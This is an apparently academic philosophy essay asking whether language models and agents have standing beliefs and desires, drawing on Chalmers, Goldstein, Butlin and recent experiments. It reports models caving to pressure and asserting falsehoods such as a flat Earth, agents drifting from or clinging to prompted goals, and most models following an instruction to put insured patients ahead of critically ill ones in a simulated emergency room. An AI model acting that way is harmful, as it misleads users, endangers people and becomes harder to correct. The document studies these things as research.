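All 16 models tested, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, gave way at some point. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model, asked to take a risk "just between us", declared that the Earth was flat. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted emotional appeals much better but eventually gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. None of them stood by the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

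The bar for counting a model as having given way was fairly low. The researchers ran each 20-turn conversation five times and counted a turn against the model if it gave way in even one run. Suspending judgement counted as giving way, as did endorsing the falsehood. By that standard, Hume's philosopher gives up her belief in the external world when she doubts it while reasoning, even though she believes in it again when she plays backgammon. Some models also went back to the truth later in the same conversation. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, and they acknowledge that a model may just be going along with the user without saying so.

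There is a more basic reason these results don't show that the weights lack beliefs. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model starts every new conversation in the same state. The DeepSeek model that called the Earth flat will tell the next user that it is round. If its weights hold a belief about the Earth's shape, the argument changed the model's answers in one conversation but not the belief.

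### Belief, readiness or mere capacity

By commonsense standards, a capable model's weights seem to hold the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. The state persists while nobody uses the model, much as the anaesthetized patient's memory of where she parked does. When someone plans a trip, the state combines with other information to guide what the model books. The model doesn't have to find the fact in its surroundings or work it out, so this is more than what Audi calls a disposition to believe. Ramsey and colleagues could still object that the weights don't store the fact separately from everything else. But nobody has shown that the brain stores beliefs separately either, and most of us would still credit people with beliefs if it turned out that the brain doesn't.

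A fact trained into the weights fits the role of belief worst in how it responds to evidence. If France moved its capital to Lyon, a user could tell the model, and it would take account of the move for the rest of the conversation. In the next conversation, it would treat Paris as the capital again. While the weights stay fixed, evidence can't change the belief stored in them, and a conversation can only override it. This is a serious departure from the role of belief, but it affects how the state changes, not what the state does in the meantime.

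In the kidney patient's case, the weights hold only a disposition to believe. The model has no belief about him until it has his details.

Whether the weights hold a belief depends partly on how much it takes to produce a model that asserts it. A model will say the Earth is round when asked in almost any ordinary way, but it takes several turns of persistent pressure to make it say the Earth is flat. Similarly, a man who would adopt a cult's doctrines after a month in its compound doesn't believe them now. A sceptic might say that the weights believe nothing and perhaps hold only the capacity to produce believers of every kind, since the same weights can produce either answer. That description fits better where small changes in the conversation decide the answer, as they did for many of the moral dilemmas that GPT-5 debated. On those questions the weights may hold no belief on either side.

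Whether the assistant's weights hold the belief that the chilli oil contains peanuts depends on how the supermarket trained it. If it warns people who ask about the chilli oil, but not people who ask which oils contain peanuts, its weights hold at best an in-between belief. An assistant without that training could probably answer both questions just after a customer told it about the label. Until her conversation ends, there is a stronger case that this assistant believes the oil contains peanuts than that the trained one does.

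## Two conversations with one model that hold opposite views

Two users can lead one model to opposite conclusions on the same afternoon. Suppose a town wants to build a footbridge. One engineer gives a model the drawings and load calculations, and it concludes that the design is safe. In a separate conversation, her colleague gives it the same drawings and a report on wind-tunnel tests, and it concludes that the design is unsafe. Both engineers then turn to other work. An hour later, each asks, in the same conversation as before, whether the bridge could carry the crowd at the summer festival. The model tells the first engineer that it could and tells her colleague that it couldn't.

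Within each conversation, the view behaves much like a belief. It persists when the subject changes, it guides the model's advice, and good evidence could change it. But if a third user asks about the bridge without supplying any documents, the model replies that it has no information about the bridge.

### One model with two views

If the model is the believer, it holds two contradictory views, as people sometimes do. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, and corrected the inconsistency once he put them together. The model can't do the same unless someone pastes text from one conversation into the other, because the conversations don't otherwise affect each other.

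The two views also resemble Bratman's acceptance in a context, in which an agent relies on a claim in one situation and not in another, since each is limited to one conversation. But an agent accepts a claim in a context for practical reasons, and the model has no practical reason to treat the bridge as safe for one engineer and unsafe for the other. It holds different views because it read different documents in the two conversations.

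The view that the bridge is safe persists in the model while the first engineer talks about something else. But it has no effect on what the model is doing in other conversations at that moment, including the advice it gives her colleague about the same bridge. It seems more accurate to say that the model has no belief about the bridge, only a readiness to form one when someone supplies the evidence.

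If each conversation has its own believer, neither believer contradicts itself. They disagree, as the two engineers might, and each may keep its view for as long as it exists.

### Model, machine, instance or thread

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what is on the other side of such a conversation. He has received hundreds of emails from people who came to regard a chatbot as at least a colleague, often one with a name and projects of its own. Beckmann and Butlin list five things that he wants from a good answer:

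- Interactivity. The interlocutor really processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
- Persistence. It lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence. Its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness. The beliefs and desires that a theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have.
- Unity. It is a single system.

He considers four main candidates, and each gives a different result for the bridge.

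| Candidate | What it is | Its view of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the architecture and weights define | Safe in one conversation, unsafe in another, none elsewhere |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | Possibly both at once |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | One view, until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
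| Thread | A series of instances that take over the conversation from one another | One view, until the conversation ends |

Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract object that needn't run anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any one description to fit. Hardware does run and change, but a service may send successive messages to different data centres. One chip can also handle many conversations at once, so it might process both engineers' questions at the same time.

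The virtual instance avoids both problems, but it ends whenever the service switches to another model, so Chalmers prefers the thread. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Chalmers defines one instance as the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history as its own context (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He calls this "roughly a 'memory' relation". Congdon thinks that switching from GPT-5's quick version to its slower one starts a second thread, but by Chalmers's definition the same thread continues, because the slower version receives the history. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance because they think the internal links within one model matter more than the shared text.

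*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's example of one thing that moves between machines like this, the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world keep the cart going, but the customer still has one cart, and the books she put in it yesterday are still there today.

### Severance

Chalmers (2025), in *Identity and Consciousness in Large Language Models*, compares the thread with a character in the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that divides their memories. A person's "innie" at work and "outie" at home remember nothing of each other's lives.

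Suppose an innie reads the load calculations at his desk and concludes that the bridge is safe, while his outie reads about the wind-tunnel tests in a newspaper and concludes that it isn't. If personal identity depends on the body, they are one man with contradictory beliefs, but if it depends on memories, desires and other psychological links, they are two people who disagree. Chalmers sympathizes with the psychological view for both humans and AI, though he doesn't claim to settle the dispute.

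The comparison helps show how a belief can be standing but confined to one setting. The innie stops thinking about the bridge when he leaves the office and still considers it safe when he returns the next morning, although his view doesn't affect his outie's evening. But his brain stores what he has learned at work, separately from what his outie has learned, whereas the engineers' conversations don't change the model's weights. Each conversation has only its own text, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks a transcript is more like a notebook than a memory.

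### Beliefs that earn their keep

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a similar division on interpretationist grounds. For them, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing those states to it predicts its behaviour well enough. To find the believer, we look for something whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. The predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of behaviour, and be practical to work out.

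If we say that the model as a whole believes the bridge is safe, we predict the wrong answer for the second engineer. We could say that it believes the bridge is safe in the first engineer's conversation and unsafe in the second's, but we would have to add a clause for every other conversation in the world, and nobody could use such a list. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that attributing beliefs and desires to the model doesn't predict its behaviour adequately. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related worry that a model could represent the world but behave in too disorganized a way to have beliefs.

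A single conversation is much easier to predict. If we assume that the second engineer's interlocutor believes the bridge is unsafe and wants to help him, we can predict that it will advise against the festival, object to a press release that calls the design proven, and suggest dampers if he asks how to spend the remaining budget.

For the same reason, Goldstein and Lederman's approach rules out believers that are too small as well as ones that are too large. If we posited a new believer for every message, we would attribute the same belief forty times to forty believers, and none of those attributions would predict anything about the next message.

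### The Ruthless Queen and the bard

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) take the believer to be the character that the model and its user sustain together. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. In John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, and a small group of lit squares called a glider seems to crawl across it. Anyone who tracks the glider can predict the grid far more easily than someone who works out every square. Dennett thinks this ease of prediction is enough to make the pattern real, and that mental states are real in the same way.

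Characters can pass part of this test without having minds. Keeling and Street describe two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum. Callum predicts the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court, and he could hardly predict it from the activity of Roberta's neurons.

But he could predict the game just as well from what Roberta wants and what she believes about her character. This explanation needs two minds instead of four. It also works outside the game and accounts for moments when Callum stops playing to complain that the Queen would never do that. So Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind.

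They then ask whether anything could replace the chatbot's character as the players replace the Queen. The model might be the player, but they think it lacks the unified psychology this would require, partly because several models may contribute to one character. They also cite early evidence that chatbots outside a dialogue behave much like models not trained as assistants. Or the user might be pretending, like Chuck in the film *Cast Away*, who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. But Wilson never answers, and if Chuck's brother joined him on the island, nothing about the ball would lead them to the same predictions. By contrast, two people who made the same wrong guess about a chatbot's answer would both have reason to revise it in the same way.

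If the character is the believer, the same believer continues when the conversation moves to another server, because the second server runs a functional duplicate of the model. Keeling and Street argue that a different model can also continue the character if its dispositions are similar enough. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men hold in turn. Continuity fails only if the replacement can't represent the character and continue the conversation accordingly. The character can persist through a slow drift in personality, but a prompt that suddenly turns the assistant into something else may replace one character with another.

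The argument about the Queen can also be used against the view it was meant to support. The two engineers' interlocutors have the same manners, know the same physics and refuse the same requests. They disagree only because they have read different documents. We could therefore say that one mind is at work in both, as one Roberta might play two queens, and avoid positing millions of extra minds.

Keeling and Street would reply that the model has no single psychology, but the last section gave some reason to think its weights hold standing beliefs about subjects such as Paris. Their stronger reply is that we can't predict either answer about the festival from the common psychology until we add what has happened in that conversation. This shows that the prediction requires conversation-bound states, but it is less clear that each set of those states belongs to a separate mind.

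### How much a cheap belief settles

Keeling and Street claim to show only what is plausible if interpretationism is true. Many philosophers reject interpretationism, and DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes mental states to AI systems too freely.

Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. Schwitzgebel's belief* leaves out consciousness, whereas a quasi-belief needn't be a mental state at all. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", and says that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map can have them about the shape of an apartment.

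Congdon objects that the idea then applies too widely to explain much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about its user, and we would still have to find out which quasi-beliefs are beliefs. This objection is fair if someone uses the term to show that the engineer's interlocutor believes the bridge is safe, but Chalmers doesn't use it that way. The term lets him ask which thing has the quasi-belief before anyone has decided whether it is a real belief.

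While a Roomba sits on its charger, it still has its map, and it will use the map when it next sets off. If it has quasi-beliefs, some of them are standing ones. So a simple machine can also have states that persist while unused, and a sceptic can grant that the engineers' conversations have such states without granting that anything on the model's side has beliefs.

Congdon also doubts that these states are stable enough to count as psychological. He writes that the model's quasi-beliefs invert at once when it is told to act as a villain. But a model playing a villain who calls the bridge safe may go on treating it as unsafe, much as Llama kept modern views of the aether while it played Darwin. Congdon's more puzzling example is a user who orders the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. If the second engineer did this for ten messages and then asked about the festival,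 a good model would presumably still warn him. The easiest explanation is that his interlocutor held the view all along but had no occasion to use it. Anyone who says that the interpreter was a different interlocutor has to explain why the view came back without new evidence.

### Shrinking the believer to fit the belief

It is suspicious to divide a model into conversations and then say that a belief lasts for its believer's whole life, because any state would pass that test if we made the believer small enough. A woman falling asleep might think for a second that next door's dog hasn't barked. If we counted the woman during that second as a separate subject, the thought would last for that subject's whole life, but nobody would call it a standing belief.

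A thread isn't tailored to one belief in this way, because Chalmers defines it by which instance receives which text, and it has many other states that come and go. So a thread can outlast its view about the bridge, as when the interlocutor calls the design unsafe at message five and safe at message thirty. In over half the debates that Geng and colleagues arranged, GPT-5's stated views shifted while the conversation continued.

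Still, the choice of what to count as the believer guarantees some of the results. Coherence is one of Chalmers's five requirements, and Goldstein and Lederman look for a coherent set of beliefs from the start. Both approaches count the model's conflicting answers to the engineers against it, so the believers they settle on are bound to have fewer contradictions. And if the conversation is the believer, its end can't count as forgetting, just as a traveller's death isn't forgetting.

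Given these guarantees, the phrase "its whole life" is almost no evidence of a standing belief. The traveller had a standing belief about gate 14 because she kept it while reading a novel, and she would have had it even if she had died a minute later. We can apply the same test to the first engineer's conversation, without deciding who the believer is, by copying the conversation while she is busy with drainage in the car park and asking the copy about the festival.

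The choice of believer does change how widely the state should operate. A belief that belongs to the model should show up wherever the model discusses the bridge, which this one doesn't, while a belief that belongs to one conversation only needs to show up in that conversation.

### A conversation copied in two

Copying a conversation raises a difficulty for the thread itself. Suppose the first engineer's conversation has reached message twenty, and the model's view is still that the bridge is safe. She gives a copy to a trainee, who continues from there. He finds a mistake in the load calculations, and the model's view in his copy changes to the bridge being unsafe, while its view in her conversation stays the same.

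The next instance in each copy is a successor of the last one before the split by Chalmers's definition, because both receive the same history. The original interlocutor can't be identical to the interlocutors in both copies, since they now disagree. We might say that hers is the original and his is new, but the only difference is whose account holds the text. We might say instead that there were two threads from the start, which overlapped for twenty messages, but then the number of believers at message ten depends on whether somebody makes a copy later. Or we might say that the old thread ended and two new ones began, in which case she destroyed a believer by sharing a file, even though both new threads keep everything it knew.

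None of these options is attractive, but what happens to the view is much clearer than what happens to whoever holds it. Just after the split, before the trainee wrote anything, both copies would have said yes to the festival. Keeling and Street explain continuity through Derek Parfit's idea of causal links between earlier and later mental states, and one earlier state can have such links to two later ones. Whether we count this as one belief that continues in both copies or as two beliefs with a common origin seems to matter very little for predicting what either copy will do.

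The engineers' original conversations are also branches, in a sense, because both began from the same weights and the same company instructions and separated with the first message. If the trainee's copy is a second believer because it now has a different view, so is the colleague's conversation. But the copies share twenty messages about this bridge, while the engineers' conversations share only the model's training and the company's instructions. The belief that steel rusts could therefore belong to the model as a whole, while the belief that this bridge is safe could belong at most to the branches that grew from her first twenty messages, and only until one of them gave it up.

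### A conversation reopened after a year

Suppose the engineer closes her conversation and reopens it a year later. If the provider still runs the same model, her interlocutor will again tell her that the bridge is safe. Chalmers's definition sets no limit on the time between an instance and its successor, so the thread continues, and the disposition to say the bridge is safe was present all year.

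Keeling and Street's position is harder to apply. They hold that a character that a model could produce but hasn't is only a potential mind, and becomes actual when a conversation brings out its dispositions. If the mind exists only during conversation, it had no belief in March, and probably none on the first night either. They could instead say that a character, once actual, continues as long as its conversation can resume, as a person does through sleep. That would allow standing beliefs, but it would also mean that an unopened file can keep a mind in existence for a year.

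The provider has quite likely also retired the model by then. Suppose a better model takes over, reads the old calculations and immediately writes that the bridge is unsafe because the calculations ignore the wind. On the thread view, the engineer's interlocutor has changed its mind without any new evidence from her, while on the virtual instance view, a new interlocutor disagrees with the previous one. The second description seems better here because the two answers differ only due to the weights. If the new model agreed that the bridge was safe, the engineer would have little reason to care which description was right.

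She may also never come back. The believer might then stop existing at the conversation's last message, or it might last until the provider deletes the file. If it lasts until deletion, the provider could prolong a belief about a footbridge by changing its data-retention policy.

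## A goal given for one conversation

A company can give a model a goal for one conversation as easily as an engineer can give it load calculations. Suppose a pump manufacturer uses an agent, a model that sends emails and places orders through other software. In the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the transcript, the company tells the agent to keep the company's emissions low. The agent then spends six hours chasing unpaid invoices, correcting addresses and rewriting the staff handbook. When a clerk asks it to get forty crates from Milan to Rotterdam by Friday, it books a train, although a lorry would have cost slightly less and nobody has mentioned emissions since the system prompt.

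If an employee had done this, we might say that she wanted to keep emissions low, or that she was only doing what her manager told her to do. We could describe the agent either way too.

### Wanting something all day

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman distinguishes occurrent wants from standing wants. An occurrent want is an event in consciousness, as when a thirsty walker longs for water. A standing want is a disposition to have occurrent wants, and it lasts for a reasonable length of time. A student's standing want to become a surgeon affects what she does by producing occurrent wants, such as wanting to get to an anatomy lecture on time.

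By this definition, an agent without consciousness has neither occurrent nor standing wants, since a standing want is a disposition to have occurrent ones. The standard theory of desire avoids this result because it doesn't require consciousness. If the agent would also book the train in a copy of the conversation made at noon, when it is busy with the handbook, then it already has the disposition at noon. But this doesn't establish whether the disposition is a desire, because an instruction can also stay in force all day.

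Philosophers also distinguish intrinsic desires, for something for its own sake, from instrumental desires, for something as a means. A blog post, *theorizing about desire* (2008), gives the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw to escape. A useless hacksaw would leave him in prison, and he would stop wanting one if a guard left the door open. Yet he might want one for months, so an instrumental desire can also be a standing desire. The post counts only ultimate desires, but its main question is normative. The prisoner's desire for a hacksaw matters a great deal in explaining why he is bribing the cook.

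### Three readings of the instruction

The agent could be in any of these states when it books the train:

- A new standing desire. Reading the prompt gave it an intrinsic desire for low emissions, which it has for the rest of the conversation.
- An instrumental desire. Training gave it a lasting desire to do what the company asks, and it wants low emissions because the company asked for them.
- An accepted goal. It treats low emissions as fixed when it plans, much as Bratman's woman treats the builders' high estimate as fixed, but it doesn't want them.

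Carruthers gives some support to the third option in *Pleasure and Desire*. He argues that affective desires, which are related to pleasure, are quite distinct from goal states, though many philosophers confuse the two. A man on a diet can have the goal of skipping dessert even though he desires only the dessert.

Three changes to the story would help to tell the readings apart.

| What happens next | New standing desire | Instrumental desire | Accepted goal |
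|---|---|---|---|
| The company cancels the target, and a train and a lorry are otherwise equally good | Still prefers the train | No preference | No preference |
| The agent reads that the director no longer cares about the target, though the instruction still stands | Keeps to it | Loses interest in it | Keeps to it until someone changes the instruction |
| While checking an address, it notices that the heating is on in an empty warehouse | Reports it | Reports it | Probably doesn't |

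The third row relies on the idea that desires make people look for opportunities to satisfy them. Someone who has only accepted a limit on emissions stays within it when she makes plans for other reasons, but she doesn't look for further ways to cut emissions.

In the first test, the company should cancel the instruction in a later message instead of deleting it from the transcript. Deleting it would remove what the state depends on, so the result would be no more informative than a person losing a desire when part of their memory is erased. The test also needs a comparison with the same model in a conversation that never mentioned emissions. Many models may choose the train anyway, and the instruction can't have created a preference that was already there.

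### How agents lose a goal

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't presume that language model agents can sustain coherent goals, because the agents inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them. Several experiments have measured how well agents sustain their goals.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The best of the four was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to minimize the emissions of the companies in its portfolio or to maximize profits. No share served both goals. Each simulated quarter, the agent received news and prices and bought or sold shares. It also received emails and articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, for example by praising more profitable competitors, but none contained an instruction to change its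 goal.

The researchers compared the share of the budget that each agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. After 30 quarters, agents whose prompt simply said to minimize emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents with the profit goal drifted further, to between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a sentence that began "Remember: your one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift.

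Switching goals was harder for the agents. In another version, the prompt told them to pursue profits first, as a means to cutting emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Across models, agents more often kept shares they should have sold than bought the wrong new ones.

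Two further experiments more closely resemble the case of the pump company's agent, which spent its day on unrelated work. In one, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the agents drifted much less than they had after pursuing profits, so distance from the instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. In the other, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of what they have already done, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If they are right, the pump company's agent might drift less from its emissions goal after six hours of handling invoices than after one hour of booking air freight.

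Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) ÷ total budget.

When the whole budget is invested, this measure is the fraction in the wrong shares. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal. Perrier and Bennett's warning therefore seems too strong for a simple goal like this one.

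The newer models did worse when Menon and colleagues had them continue a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The researchers also ran two tests of how the models respond to conflicting instructions. In one, the goal in the system prompt changed after 15 quarters from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions. In the other, a user's message contradicted the system prompt from the start.

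| Model | Takes over a drifting transcript | System prompt changes to the opposite goal | User contradicts the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the prompt's goal | Took up the new goal | Followed the prompt every time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) | Continued the drift | Took up the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal | Usually followed the prompt |

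Qwen kept pursuing the old goal after the instruction changed, but habit explains this better than a new standing desire does, because Qwen also continued another model's mistakes, contrary to its own instructions. The researchers also applied pressure against whichever goal was current, so after the change the emails urged Qwen to return to pursuing profits. The prompt replaced one goal with its opposite, which is a harsher test than cancelling a goal and seeing what preference remains.

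GPT-5.1's results fit an instrumental desire to do what the system prompt asks, or an accepted goal, better than a desire for profit itself. Gemini's results fit a readiness to follow whoever gave the latest instruction. Arike and colleagues found something similar in older models, which gave in to a competing goal most readily when an email presented it as a way of being helpful, for example to pension funds. That makes sense if their wish to cut emissions depended on a more basic wish to help.

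Other failures suggest that the agents were following the wording of the goal more than pursuing its purpose. GPT-5-mini often left money in unprofitable shares it already held, until the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to use the entire budget, including those holdings. A fund manager who wanted profits would have sold the shares without being told. Menon and colleagues think the prompt may just have been ambiguous. A cautious employee might also hesitate to sell what someone else had bought, but would probably ask whether to sell it.

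They ran a second set of simulations in a hospital emergency room, where they prompted the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill they were. At each step, critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying, and the administration sent messages urging the agent to prioritize by severity instead. Most of the newer models largely followed the original instruction. It would be odd to infer that these models had come to want insured people to be seen first, since they presumably had no such wish just before the prompt. Acceptance seems a more natural description, though the agents may also have guessed that the patients weren't real.

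### A desire written in plain English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires. In their example, a simulated townsperson's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in town, asked them what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. As with belief, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for the desire in the agent's stored text, where the best candidate is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

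They argue that most theories of desire agree about this case. The sentence gives the agent the dispositions that Stalnaker's definition of desire requires. Without it, an observer would struggle to explain her long series of conversations, which should satisfy an interpretationist. Representationalists want an inner state that has meaning, causes behaviour and largely obeys common-sense generalizations about desire, and the sentence seems to meet all three conditions. It also plays the role Lewis would look for, because the town's designers built the system to work that way.

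Theories that tie desire to pleasure are an exception. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses a desire that P as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines that P. On this view, an agent that never feels anything has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still desire what she is trying to achieve.

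The pump company's prompt reads "Keep emissions low" instead of "You desire that emissions are low", but a functionalist can't give this difference much weight, because both sentences enter the network as text and lead it to choose the train. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. The company's agent has tools and keeps the same goal all day, so it seems closer to the character planning her party.

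The most serious objection comes from a case by Warren Quinn. Radioman has a state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't enjoy the music and sees nothing good about the radio being on. His state combines with his beliefs to produce action, yet it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on in the way people ordinarily want things. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, explains how Patrick Butlin uses this case against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Butlin accepts that the language agents they discuss are agents and represent goals, but he denies that representing a goal is enough for desiring it.

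Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who know Quinn's case, suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals. That may explain why the character is attracted to sending invitations, but it doesn't explain why she would be attracted to the party, because the party is one of her basic goals. Radioman might reason brilliantly about ladders and batteries to reach a radio on a high shelf and still see nothing good in turning it on.

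### Butlin's two conditions

According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. First, the system must use the state in practical reasoning, where it can succeed or fail at choosing actions that serve its objectives. A language model is trained mainly to predict text, so it is an open question whether it has learned to reason this way or only to imitate people who do. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. People do this when they try something and find it disappointing, get frustrated when two desires conflict, or decide on reflection that a desire isn't worth having. The townspeople can reflect on their memories, but their designers fix their goals, so Butlin concludes that they probably don't have desires.

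The second condition seems too demanding if it concerns how a desire began. A woman who wakes from an operation with a sudden passion for the piano might take lessons, rearrange her week around them and be miserable when she has to miss one. We would say she wants to play, even if the only explanation is an accident of surgery. Whether she has the desire depends on how it fits with the rest of her mind now and whether she could revise it. A related worry in the slides is that the condition may describe typical human desires without being necessary for desire.

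Butlin could accept this and still doubt that the pump company's agent wants low emissions. Nothing it does during the day could leave it disappointed with low emissions or make it care less about them. But the agent doesn't adopt every goal it is given. If the prompt had told it to hide a chemical spill from inspectors, a well-trained model would probably have refused, so its existing goals help keep new ones consistent with them.

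Butlin's later work is less dismissive of desire in these systems. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes his handbook chapter *Desire in AI* as weighing the arguments on both sides and using AI to test proposed conditions for desire. In their 2026 paper, Beckmann and Butlin cite the chapter among works arguing that language models can form something like particular mental states, in this case desires. In an earlier paper, Butlin argues that hunger is a more basic drive rather than a desire. A model's trained tendency to comply might likewise be more like hunger than like a desire for bread. If so, the emissions goal isn't strictly an instrumental desire, because there is no desire for it to serve.

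### What training leaves in every conversation

Some desire-like states don't depend on the prompt. Recent measurements suggest that language models have some preferences that are coherent over time even when no prompt or other software supplies them. Earlier, a commenter on the LessWrong post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* had agreed that models don't seem to have such preferences.

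Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open models choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing on a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. From the choices, they calculated a score for how much each model favoured each task. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the network's activity as it read a single task. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with scores from a separate run at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B, where 1 is a perfect match. The models had no instructions about what to prefer, so the pattern must come from their weights.

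The direction the probe found also influenced Gemma's choices. When the researchers added it to the activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that chance to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

A prompt can shift these preferences for the length of a conversation. When the researchers wrote "you adore cheese", Gemma favoured tasks about cheese, and the probe predicted the size of such shifts very well. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe's ratings of harmful and harmless material reversed. A text-analysis model given the same conversations showed no reversal, which suggests that the probe wasn't just picking up the words of the prompt.

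If the instruction about emissions works like the one about cheese, the agent's network may represent the train as the better option, using the same resources that it uses for its trained preferences. That would count against the idea that it merely accepts the goal. The probe may instead track how well a task complies with the prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a model choose a task that goes against its prompt. But even if they are right that the network represents options as good or bad, this can't distinguish an intrinsic desire from an instrumental one, because an agent can also represent something as good when it wants it only as a means to something else.

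The trained preferences may also help explain the results from the investment fund. Agents with plain prompts drifted much further from profits towards low emissions than in the other direction. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models already preferred low emissions or because the messages on that side were more persuasive. If the models did prefer low emissions, the pump company was partly telling its agent to do what it would have leaned towards anyway.

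It isn't obvious who has the preferences that recur. Beckmann and Butlin describe Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors upload his mind and run several copies at once. They wipe each copy's memory at the end of the day, and no copy knows of the others. But the copies all have the same temperament and values, and it is natural to call all of them Chanda. On one view that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously, the helpful assistant is likewise a single mind present in every conversation with the model. Its preference for harmless tasks would then be a standing desire of that mind, while the emissions goal would belong to only one branch of it, for one conversation.

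### Does wanting take longer than believing?

According to *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, wants are targets that people return to when something gets in the way. If hunters want a good meal and their usual prey dies out, they look for something else to eat. Returning to a target takes time, whereas a person can believe her flight leaves from gate 14 without doing anything about it. So a desire may seem to need persistence more than a belief does.

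The argument proves less than that, because a want can include a readiness to deal with obstacles that never turn up, as the traveller's one-minute want for a coffee did. But how long a person must keep wanting something in order to get it depends on what she wants. A desire to get the crates to Rotterdam by Friday has to last until Friday, since the train might be cancelled on Thursday. Keeping emissions low has no end point, so a desire for that has to last indefinitely. An agent that cared about emissions for only one booking would have wanted a low-emission delivery, rather than low emissions in general.

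Beliefs and desires also differ in the reasons they give a person to plan for the future. The engineer's interlocutor believed that the bridge was safe, but this gave it no reason to make sure that anyone would believe it next year. A manager who wants her company's emissions to stay low does have a reason to make sure that somebody keeps working on them after she retires, perhaps by briefing her successor or signing a long contract with the railway.

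The company could test its agent in the same way, by telling it at five o'clock that the conversation will be closed for good that evening. An agent that wants low emissions next year should suggest a yearly rail contract, or ask the clerk to put the target into the next agent's instructions. If it only finishes the day's bookings, it wanted at most to keep emissions low that day. The company may prefer an agent like that, since Menon and colleagues point out that agents that hold firmly to their goals may also be harder to correct.

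## People with profound amnesia

When the pump company closes its agent's conversation in the evening, the next day's agent starts without anything the first one learned. People with anterograde amnesia, which brain injury or illness can cause, are in a similar position. They can't form lasting memories of what happens after its onset, although many keep most of what they knew before. Such a patient may learn that her visitor comes from Leeds and decide to make him tea, and a few minutes later remember neither. Everyone agrees that she has beliefs and desires, so we can ask whether her short-lived belief about Leeds was a standing belief while it lasted, without first settling whether she can believe anything.

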